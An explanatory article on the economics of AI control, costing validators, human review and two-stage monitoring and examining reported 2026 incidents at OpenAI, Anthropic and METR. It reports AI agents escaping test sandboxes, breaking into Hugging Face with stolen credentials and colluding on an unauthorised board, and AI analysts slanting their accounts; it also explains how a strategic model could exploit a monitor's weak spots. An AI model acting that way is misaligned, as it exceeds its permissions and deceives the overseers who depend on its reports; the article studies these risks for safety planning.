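# Spending a limited budget on AI control: what it costs and gains to have AI models check other AI models

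## What a control budget buys and when a check is worth its cost

AI control refers to measures meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if the system's aims are bad. The nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term in December 2023. The measures apply mainly to AI agents, which are models that can run code, edit files and send messages on their own, rather than only answer as a chatbot does. Alignment is the better-known project of making an AI system's aims and conduct what its developers and users intend. According to *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), alignment is meant to keep an agent from attempting harm, while control is meant to keep the attempt from succeeding.

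Developers have reason to fund both alignment and control because either may fail. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* compares an AI developer to a company that takes security seriously, which limits the damage a few dishonest employees can do rather than trying to make sure that every employee is honest. A catastrophe then happens only if alignment and control both fail. Google DeepMind plans for its own internal agents in much the same way. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) likens control to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but can still brake. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended. One recent incident happened during testing at Taylor and Goldowsky-Dill's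 own institute, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

In AI safety, "control" usually covers both preventing failures and detecting and repairing them afterwards. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for whatever prevents a failure before or while it happens, and calls later detection and repair "oversight". A budget has to cover both under either definition.

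### What the money goes on

A control budget is most commonly spent on a validator, an AI model that checks the work or conduct of another AI model. Monitoring means running a validator on a model's activity while the model is in use or in training. The validator reads the transcript, which records the model's actions and, where available, its written reasoning, and flags anything that looks wrong.

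Somebody then has to decide whether the alarm is real, so most budgets also include human review. A developer can also restrict access, for instance by letting an agent propose changes to the company's code but not apply them. It can pay for an outside audit. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes one kind, in which independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its claims about its own monitoring, such as the claim that monitors cover every place where agents run. Finally, the developer can choose not to release a model, or keep it away from work that is hard to oversee.

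Validators use compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% and also paused some training, which caused delays. Such overhead can change a lot. Anthropic cut the overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. They also mention the cost of storing and processing a log of everything an agent does, which is easy to forget.

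Human review takes time from skilled people, who are in short supply. Restricting an agent's access takes little compute, but the agent gets less done. A model that isn't deployed does no work. CSET adds that companies racing each other find any such burden hard to justify, which is one reason to know how much a given check helps.

### Counting the alarms

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A validator checks every action. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

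The base rate is the share of checked actions that are harmful, here 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the check flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, and it follows from the other three numbers. The check flags 90 of the 100 harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged actions are harmful, so precision is about 0.9%, and a reviewer sees about 111 false alarms for every real one.

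At $0.01 per check, the checks cost $10,000. If reviewing an alarm costs $5, the alarms cost another $50,445. The total is $60,445 for 90 catches, or about $670 per catch. Most of that money is spent checking and reviewing harmless actions. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Precision | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
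| None | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | $672 |
| Recall of 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% | $605 |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | $172 |
| 1,000 harmful actions | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | $72 |
| 10 harmful actions | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | $6,672 |

Perfect recall takes a tenth off the cost of a catch. A tenfold cut in false positives takes off three quarters.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them left by real intruders. Even if a detector never misses an intruder, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems.

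Detectors built for AI agents have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector ranks a run in which an attacker has taken over the agent above a harmless run 88% of the time. Yet when 2% of runs are under attack and the threshold is set to catch about 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms are real. Precision also depended on which harmless runs were in the test, because those that resemble attacks are flagged more often. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation for human auditors in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. At a base rate of 1%, about 1.6% of flagged cases would be real.

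A base rate of 1 in 10,000 looks high, if anything, for serious misconduct. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest level. These figures count alerts, though, not confirmed problems. At Google DeepMind, Shah and Flynn write, most flagged events came from agents that misread an instruction or were too eager to finish the job, rather than from hostile models.

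*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that the number of alarms reviewers can read determines the false-positive rate. In practice, then, a developer may not be able to choose that rate by weighing costs. A team with time for 2,000 alarms per million actions has to run the validator at a false-positive rate of about 0.2% and accept whatever recall that setting gives.

Recall figures also depend on the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's routine requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and an AI check stopped 89%. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the AI check caught 83% of 52 dangerous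 actions taken from real sessions. Two or three more misses would have lowered that figure by about 4 to 6 percentage points.

### When a single check pays

Without a check, the expected loss from an action is the chance that it is harmful times the loss if it is. A check removes the share of that loss that it catches in time. In exchange the developer pays for the check itself and for handling whatever alarms come out of it. So the check pays when

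chance of harm × recall × loss > cost of checking + expected cost of handling alarms.

The last term is the cost of one alarm times the chance that an action sets one off, rightly or wrongly. In the example that chance is 10,089 in 1,000,000, so the right-hand side is $0.01 + $0.05, or about six cents per action. The left-hand side is 0.0001 × 0.9 × loss. The two sides are equal when the loss is about $670, which is necessarily the same as the cost per catch. This validator therefore costs more than it saves if a harmful action does $200 of damage on average, but saves far more than it costs if the average is $5,000.

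"Loss" here means the part of the damage that an alarm can still prevent. If the alarm arrives after the agent has deleted a database, the loss includes only the damage that a quick repair can prevent. Recall must be measured over all the agent's actions, including those the validator doesn't check. If the validator covers only 80% of actions, a recall of 90% on those actions is 72% overall. Shah and Flynn track coverage and time-to-response alongside recall, and the break-even rule needs all three.

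*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) formalises the threshold for a firm that deploys AI. It multiplies the size of a breach loss by the capability of the AI system, both on a suitable scale. If the product is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing on dedicated defence, because even the first dollar would avert less than a dollar of losses. Above 1, the best spending per unit of AI deployed is the square root of the product, minus 1, so the firm should spend one unit on defence when the product is 4 and two when it is 9. A firm above the threshold should therefore spend more on defence when it upgrades to a more capable AI model.

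The same reasoning applies to how strict a check should be. Anthropic published error rates for two versions of its check. The cautious version missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. The full version missed 17% and wrongly flagged 0.4%. At the running example's prices, which are not Anthropic's, the cautious version would cost about $435,000 and catch 93 of the 100 harmful actions, while the full version would cost about $30,000 and catch 83. The ten or so extra catches cost about $39,000 each, so they are worth having only if a harmful action does more damage than that. In Anthropic's product, a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, which costs far less than $5 of somebody's time, so a strict check is easier to justify there.

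Actions also differ in how much harm they can do. In Srikumar and Nguyen's comparison, an agent that summarises meeting notes can do less harm than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They criticise companies for deciding what to monitor by engineering budget rather than by risk. The break-even rule supports them, because the same six-cent check can be worth its cost on the loans but not on the notes.

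### Splitting a budget among several measures

A developer with a fixed budget should divide it so that the last dollar spent on each measure averts the same loss. If the last dollar spent on validators averts $3 of losses and the last dollar spent on human review averts $2, moving a dollar from review to validators averts another $1 of losses.

The rule relies on diminishing returns, meaning that the first dollars spent on a measure avert more loss than later ones. Suppose a developer has a budget of 5 to split between two measures. Spending x on the stronger one averts a loss of 10√x, and spending x on the weaker one averts 5√x. The next small amount of money then averts 5/√x per unit on the stronger measure and 2.5/√x on the weaker, where x is the amount already spent on that measure. These rates are equal when the stronger measure gets four times as much, so the best split is 4 and 1,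 which averts 20 + 5 = 25. An even split averts 23.7, which is still more than the 22.4 averted by spending everything on the stronger measure.

At the best split, the last unit spent on either measure still averts 2.5 units of loss, which suggests that a budget of 5 is too small. A developer free to set the budget would keep spending until the last unit averted exactly one unit of loss, which happens at 25 units on the first measure and 6.25 on the second.

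Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, prove a version of the rule for AI systems. They write expected loss as the chance that the system fails, times the chance that a failure turns into harm, times the severity of the harm. Testing lowers the chance of failure, and oversight lowers the chance that a failure turns into harm. Because the terms multiply, each kind of spending changes the value of the other. A dollar of oversight prevents more loss when the system fails more often. The square-root example leaves out this interaction and adds the two benefits. Adding also overstates the combined value of measures that catch the same problems, such as two validators with correlated errors (mistakes that both tend to make on the same cases).

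*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a spending ceiling from information security to the whole budget. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. If each harmful action in the running example costs $1,000, the expected loss is $100,000 and the ceiling is about $37,000. The original validator costs $60,445 and averts $90,000 in losses, so it passes the break-even test, but it is well over the ceiling, which suggests looking for something cheaper. A validator with the error rates of Anthropic's full version costs about $30,000 and averts $83,000, for a net gain of roughly $53,000, compared with $30,000 for the original.

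### Where the arithmetic strains

This approach works well for deleted files but much less well for the harms that control researchers worry about most. If the loss is put at $10 billion, the validator in the example pays for itself even if only one action in 150 billion is catastrophic. Nobody can tell a risk of that size from one a hundred times smaller, at which the validator would not pay for itself. The $10 billion figure is also made up. The rule for splitting a budget is less affected by these problems. If two measures guard against the same catastrophe, its severity appears on both sides of Srivastava and Sah's equation and cancels, so a developer can compare the measures without settling what the catastrophe would cost.

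The calculation still needs probabilities, and those are often guesses. Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. From that loss they infer a 98% chance of failure per release. One disaster is too little evidence for that figure, so their estimates of what better testing or oversight would have saved are unreliable too. Redwood Research is more open about the guesswork. If a developer's tests put the risk of catastrophe from a scheming model (one that hides bad aims and works against the safety measures) below 1%, its researchers think the true figure is probably 5% to 20%, because the tests may be flawed. That range is also a judgment, but it would make a control measure worth at least five times what the test result implies.

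Recall estimates are no more reliable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so a recall figure from last year's model may be too high for this year's. Likewise, unless OpenAI's monitor would have recognised scheming, the clean record at its highest alert level doesn't show that scheming is rare.

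The last difficulty, which sets control apart from ordinary quality checks, is that a model acting strategically does not err at random. Suppose a validator's 90% recall is an average of 99% on nine tenths of the harmful actions and 9% on the remaining tenth. For unintentional mistakes, the average is the right number. But a model that knew which harmful actions were in that last tenth would take only those, so recall would be 9% and the break-even loss would rise from about $670 to about $6,700.

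Redwood Research, however, counts catching a model in the act as a win in itself, because a developer with proof of the model's bad aims is far more likely to shut it down. On this view, a catch is worth more than the one loss it averts. If each harmful action has an independent 9% chance of setting off an alarm, the validator has an 85% chance of catching at least one action in a plan that requires 20, but only a 9% chance if the plan requires one.

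## OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, in an environment cut off from the internet. AI agents got out and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week later. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its monitors did not run on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

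That estimate probably makes the monitor look better than it is, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's recall on this kind of behaviour. It is also weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a model that hides bad aims. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the nonprofit evaluator METR, described the agents as chasing a score rather than following a longer-term scheme, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

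In July, OpenAI's monitors covered most of its internal coding agents and many of its largest training runs, which it considered its riskiest work. This earlier monitoring covered the tens of millions of coding sessions that IT Brief UK wrote about and raised no real alert at the highest level. The serious incident happened where there were no monitors, so recall there was zero.

### What OpenAI bought

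OpenAI announced its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward) and all tests in which a model can use tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, OpenAI monitors all use with tools. It added that rule after deciding on August 7 that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

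The overhead is roughly 20% of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting it, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it because the model attempts tasks over and over. If monitored inference made up 30% of OpenAI's total compute, monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI has not disclosed the real share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. An OpenAI spokesperson described the overhead as an internal research cost that the company will not pass on to customers. Monitoring presumably competes with other research for the same chips.

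OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads but doesn't say why. One likely reason is that its system uses more compute on activity that looks suspicious. A hacking test would then take more compute to monitor than a spreadsheet exercise of the same length.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety, and that other research and product work continued. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure.

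A pause by itself prevents little expected loss. If a developer faces a 10% yearly chance of an incident that would cost $500 million, its expected loss over two weeks is about $1.9 million, and two weeks without training could easily cost more. The pause makes more sense if the risk is far above normal until a known hole is fixed, or if it lets the company install safeguards that keep working afterwards. OpenAI gave both kinds of reasons.

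OpenAI had to pause training again within weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model escaped a restricted training environment on September 20 and that a kill switch failed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes stronger containment and the company's return to training its most advanced models.

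### Anthropic's partial pause

Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had taken the opposite position. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page risk report were followed.

On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had slowed down too. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests in outside partners' environments, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped the higher-risk part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic told Axios that it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic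 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

The dates suggest that Anthropic had already stopped some training when it said that no pause was necessary. But its statement was about pausing its most capable models, and it had stopped only some training environments. A selective pause can be more efficient than a full one. If a tenth of the training carries half of the risk, pausing only that tenth removes five times as much risk per hour of lost training as pausing everything.

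Anthropic had also been spending on staff, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from April. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of their work would cost about $19 million. Anthropic still had much the same gap as OpenAI. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most, an automated system reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

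### When 20% is worth paying

OpenAI has not published enough to show whether its monitoring is worth the money, but the break-even rule allows a rough estimate. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on the inference compute it monitors, so the 20% overhead is $20 million. Suppose also that monitoring stops 80% of incidents and that each incident would cost $500 million. Monitoring then saves an expected $400 million times the yearly chance of an incident. That equals $20 million when the chance is 5%, so monitoring saves more than it costs if the developer expects more than one such incident every 20 years.

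The $500 million is the least certain of these numbers. Forlini reported that experts told Fortune the compute OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If that were the whole loss, monitoring would save at most $12 million a year, even with an incident every year, and would always cost more than it saved. But the incident also contributed to a pause. If a day's delay costs $10 million, two weeks cost $140 million. Adding $15 million for the investigation brings the loss to $155 million, and monitoring would then break even if the yearly chance of an incident were about 16%.

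Hugging Face also suffered part of the damage. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on monitoring than would be best for everyone.

A bigger developer may face the same decision. With $1 billion of compute to monitor, the overhead is $200 million, and if the loss from an incident is still $500 million, the break-even chance rises to 50% a year. But ten times as much work by AI agents also means roughly ten times as many opportunities for an incident, so monitoring may be equally worthwhile at either size. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the risk per dollar of compute, which is presumably why OpenAI requires this monitoring only for its stronger models and only when they can use tools.

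The 80% also depends on somebody acting on the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on June 27 led OpenAI's staff to the agents' unauthorised activity. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. That alert came two weeks before the break-in, much more notice than OpenAI's new monitoring would have given. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected system offline and tightened access, according to its technical report. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

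Similarly, human reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some alarms about flawed training environments as false, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If staff wrongly dismiss half of the real alarms in the example, monitoring stops 40% of incidents instead of 80%, and the break-even chance doubles to 10%.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. This will interrupt some harmless training, but the cost looks bearable. If false alarms left 1% of the compute in the example idle, they would add $1 million a year and raise the break-even chance from 5% to 5.25%. Even with 10% idle, the break-even chance would be only 7.5%.

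A much cheaper measure might have removed most of the risk. After the incident, OpenAI repeated this kind of hacking test with the standing instructions and supporting software it uses in ChatGPT. Its models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Suppose such instructions cut the yearly chance of an incident from 50% to 0.5%. Monitoring would then cost $20 million a year and save $2 million.

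That result comes from one kind of test, and OpenAI leaves some safeguards out of such tests to see what a model can do without them. The result is still a reason to try the cheap measures first and then work out what monitoring would add. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made the related complaint to Nolan that the companies still seemed to lack serious controls that prevent incidents.

### Checking in two stages

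A developer can also reduce the compute used for monitoring by checking in two stages. The first check uses little compute and covers all activity. The second uses more and covers only what the first flags. Suppose the first check uses 1% as much compute as the activity it covers, and the second uses 20%. If the first check flags 5% of the activity, the second adds 20% of 5%, or 1%, for a total of 2%. That is a tenth of the compute needed to run the second check on everything.

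The saving comes with some loss of recall, because both checks must flag a problem to raise an alarm. If each catches 90% of the problems it receives, together they catch 90% of 90%, or 81%. A developer can recover most of the lost recall by setting the cheap check to pass on more activity. The table assumes that this setting catches 99% of problems but passes on 20% of all activity, and that every catch stops an incident. As before, the developer has $100 million of compute to monitor and an incident costs $500 million.

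| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Problems caught | Pays if the yearly chance of an incident exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly check on everything | $20 million | 90% | 4.4% |
| Cheap check passes on 5% | $2 million | 81% | 0.5% |
| Cheap check passes on 20% | $5 million | 89% | 1.1% |

The last column shows when each arrangement beats having no monitoring. To choose between arrangements, a developer has to compare the added cost with the additional incidents caught. Raising the share passed on from 5% to 20% costs another $3 million and catches about 8 more incidents in every 100, so it is worthwhile if the yearly chance of an incident is above about 7%. Running the costly check on everything adds another $15 million and catches less than one more in 100, so it would be worthwhile only for a developer that expected more than three $500 million incidents a year.

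The 81% depends on how the two checks' mistakes overlap. The pair catches 90% if the costly check misses only problems that the cheap one also misses, and 80% if it misses only problems that the cheap one caught. The costly check runs only on what the cheap one passes on, so the whole system's recall cannot exceed the cheap check's.

Two stages also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, a single validator with a 1% false-positive rate raised 9,999 false alarms. If a cheap check sends the validator only 50,000 actions, including 90 of the harmful ones, the validator catches 81 harmful actions and raises about 500 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.9% to 14%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the harmless actions that reach the validator would already have looked suspicious to the first check. If the validator wrongly flagged 10%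 of them, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms and precision would be only 1.6%.

Anthropic first looked for past incidents with a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts containing one more incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and checked them in stages, starting with a scan for signs of internet access. If a scan cost one cent per transcript and a careful reading cost $1 (both invented prices), scanning all of them would cost $4.8 million and reading all of them would cost $481 million. Reading one in a thousand would cost only $481,000. With hundreds of millions of transcripts, even a small difference in the price of a check decides whether anyone can afford to run it on all of them.

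### How fast the price can fall

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how quickly the compute needed for a check can fall. The classifiers read chatbot conversations and block harmful content, such as help with making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) reported that they added 23.7% to compute. The chatbot's refusal rate on harmless requests was also 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, although in a sample of 5,000 conversations that increase could have been due to chance.

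Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra compute was about 1% by January 2026. During a month of real use, the new version wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or 500 per million. The earlier rate was 3,800 per million, so Anthropic reports a drop of 87%.

Most of the saving seems to have come from checking in stages. Anthropic's intermediate one-stage version raised compute by 50%, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that the final system adds a fortieth as much. Some of the fall since 2025 may reflect a change of model, though. Anthropic calculated the 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 but tested the 2025 system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is probably smaller. The same check adds a smaller percentage to a larger model's compute.

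If OpenAI's overhead fell from 20% to 1%, the break-even chance in the $100 million example would fall from 5% to 0.25%. Such a fall is far from certain, because OpenAI's monitors have to detect misconduct that nobody has described yet in long records of an agent's work, while Anthropic's classifiers look for kinds of content that the company can list in advance, in conversations that are usually short. Even so, making checks cheaper can be a good use of a control budget. A developer that spent $5 million on cutting its overhead from 20% to 2% would save $18 million a year on $100 million of compute, provided that recall didn't fall.

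*Control Tax*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, made a more systematic estimate of the financial cost of control measures. It also developed monitoring strategies that balance safety against that cost.

Cheaper checks may also catch less, because models are getting harder to monitor, in some respects faster than Taylor and colleagues expected. If monitoring in the $100 million example stopped 40% of incidents instead of 80%, the overhead would have to fall from 20% to 10% to keep the break-even chance at 5%.

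## METR's $400,000 investigation with AI analysts

Investigating an incident can cost far more than detecting it. After the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings and several reasons to distrust those findings.

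The evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. By agreement with OpenAI, it did not assess the company's safeguards or the company's own investigation.

### Why AI did most of the reading

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes). The table gives an illustrative estimate of how long people would have needed to read them. It assumes one million tokens per transcript, which is low, and an adult's reading speed for ordinary prose, which is faster than people would read material like this.

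| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 1,300 transcripts × 1 million tokens | 1.3 billion tokens |
| In words | 0.75 words per token | 975 million words |
| Reading time | 250 words a minute, or 15,000 an hour | 65,000 hours |
| Working years | 2,000 hours a year | about 33 years |

Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours in total, enough to read fewer than four of the 1,300 transcripts. Even if the estimated reading time is ten times too high, they would have needed 36 times as long as they had to read them all.

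Splitting the work among a thousand people would have cut the reading to 65 hours each, but each person would have seen only one or two transcripts. This would have limited the benefit of adding readers, because the investigators worked out what had happened by tracing messages across many transcripts to the agents that wrote and read them. OpenAI would also have had to show confidential records to a thousand outsiders.

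The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent often directed a tree of other agents. These AI analysts looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read themselves.

### What the credits bought

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits for the model, and estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth. That is about $67,000 a day, or $310 per transcript. At $100 an hour, the 65,000 hours of human reading would have cost $6.5 million, or 16 times as much.

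One pass through the transcripts would have cost far less than $400,000. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, reading 1.3 billion tokens costs $6,500, so the credits would pay for about 60 passes. The real number of passes was probably lower, because the transcripts were longer than assumed in the table. But much of the money probably went on rereading the same material, since each new question about the incident can require another search.

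Speed mattered as well as price. OpenAI limits how many tokens a user can process per minute. The team's limit was 40 million on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. One pass through 1.3 billion tokens takes at least 33 minutes at the first limit and just over three at the third. With the higher limit, a team with six days can ask many more questions and has time to repeat an analysis that went wrong.

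The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, one person would need 33 hours to read a thousand pages, nearly a fifth of the 180 hours the whole team had. METR found that many of the pages were hard to understand and that they often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators could not check everything that mattered, so they largely had to trust what the analysts wrote.

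### The analysts' mistakes

While preparing an early chart, one AI analyst missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An automated search of all the transcripts found 96 cases of one kind of misconduct but missed several others the team knew about. Estimates also depended on the definition used. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in one kind of cheating under a narrow definition, compared with around 50% in earlier analyses that used a looser definition and counted some related behaviour.

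METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one episode an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious. The investigators spent more credits on having another analyst review the episode, and it wrongly suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. One of its reasons was that the other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

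This kind of slant is harder to correct than missing data. Someone who compares a chart with the records can see that half the records are missing from it. But if analysts choose which examples the investigators see, and describe them too charitably, the investigators may form a false impression even when every quotation is accurate. METR thinks this probably happened to its own investigators. The analysts may have made the agents seem more innocent than they were, or more impressive and better coordinated.

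Better prompts helped somewhat, but METR believes a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. METR gives examples rather than an error rate, because measuring a rate requires transcripts for which someone already knows what an analyst should find.

### Checking the analysts' work

The investigators tried to spot-check the analysts' claims, but a message or a line of reasoning often made little sense without much of the surrounding text. A spot check also tests only what the analyst reported. To find what the analyst left out, someone has to read the whole transcript, which takes 50 hours at the speed assumed above. Reading 20 transcripts would take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000 at $100 an hour, a quarter of what the team spent in credits. If the analysts had missed something important in one transcript out of ten, the readers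 would find about two examples.

Some checks were much cheaper because they had a definite answer and didn't require anyone to judge an agent's motives. To check how complete its data was, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so the data covered only a bit over 90% of activity on the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

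For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Agents that used the message board but stayed out of the attack were less likely to turn up, so the sample probably made participation in the attack look more common than it was, and no analyst could have fixed that. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen because they mentioned the board. The team then expanded and revised its report considerably. Spending the same credits on more analysis of the original 285 transcripts would have been a poor substitute for the new data.

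### An analyst that had taken part in the incident

About 5% of the agents in the break-in ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model. METR could not rule out that its analysts had lied to it or deliberately misled it. It noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have. It also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents colluding might make an analyst more likely to collude.

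That possibility weakens the spot checks further, because a dishonest analyst's errors, unlike a careless one's, would not be random. Using another company's model would have avoided relying on a participant, but OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send its agents' raw reasoning to a competitor.

METR nevertheless judged that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. The reading estimate supports this, since in 180 hours people could realistically have read only three or four transcripts closely, too few to show how hundreds of agents worked together. The case for AI analysts is weaker when people have more time to read transcripts themselves and test the analysts properly.

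### The price of a more rigorous investigation

In October 2026, METR published *A proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks from frontier AI development*. It estimates that a rigorous two-month investigation would take more than $10 million in credits, at least 25 times what the August team used. If two months means 40 working days, that is $250,000 a day, nearly four times the August rate. The proposed investigation would therefore be more intensive as well as longer.

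People could also use the extra time to read transcripts themselves. Three people working full-time for 40 days have about 960 hours, enough to read 19 million-token transcripts in full. That is still only 1.5% of the August collection, but it would give some idea of what the AI analysts were missing.

Whether $10 million is too much depends on what an incident costs. In the earlier example, an incident cost a developer $155 million, mostly through delay. At that cost, a $10 million investigation pays for itself if its findings lower the chance of another such incident by about 6.5 percentage points, while a $400,000 investigation needs to lower it by only about a quarter of a percentage point. So a developer should probably buy the cheaper investigation almost every time. It should buy the expensive one when the cheaper one leaves a question unanswered and the answer would change what the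 developer does next.

These sums count a dollar of credits as a dollar of cost to the developer. The actual cost is lower if the developer has spare computing capacity, and may be higher if its researchers are waiting for chips. METR could hardly pay for such work itself. It raised about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, and a single $10 million investigation would use about a seventh of that.

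### Outsiders with inside access

The August investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data, and OpenAI decided how to collect it. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, can look for problems before an incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluation itself. But METR's report strongly supports the conclusion, because it shows that OpenAI never intended to release the research model that made up most of the agents. A test before release would therefore not have covered that model.

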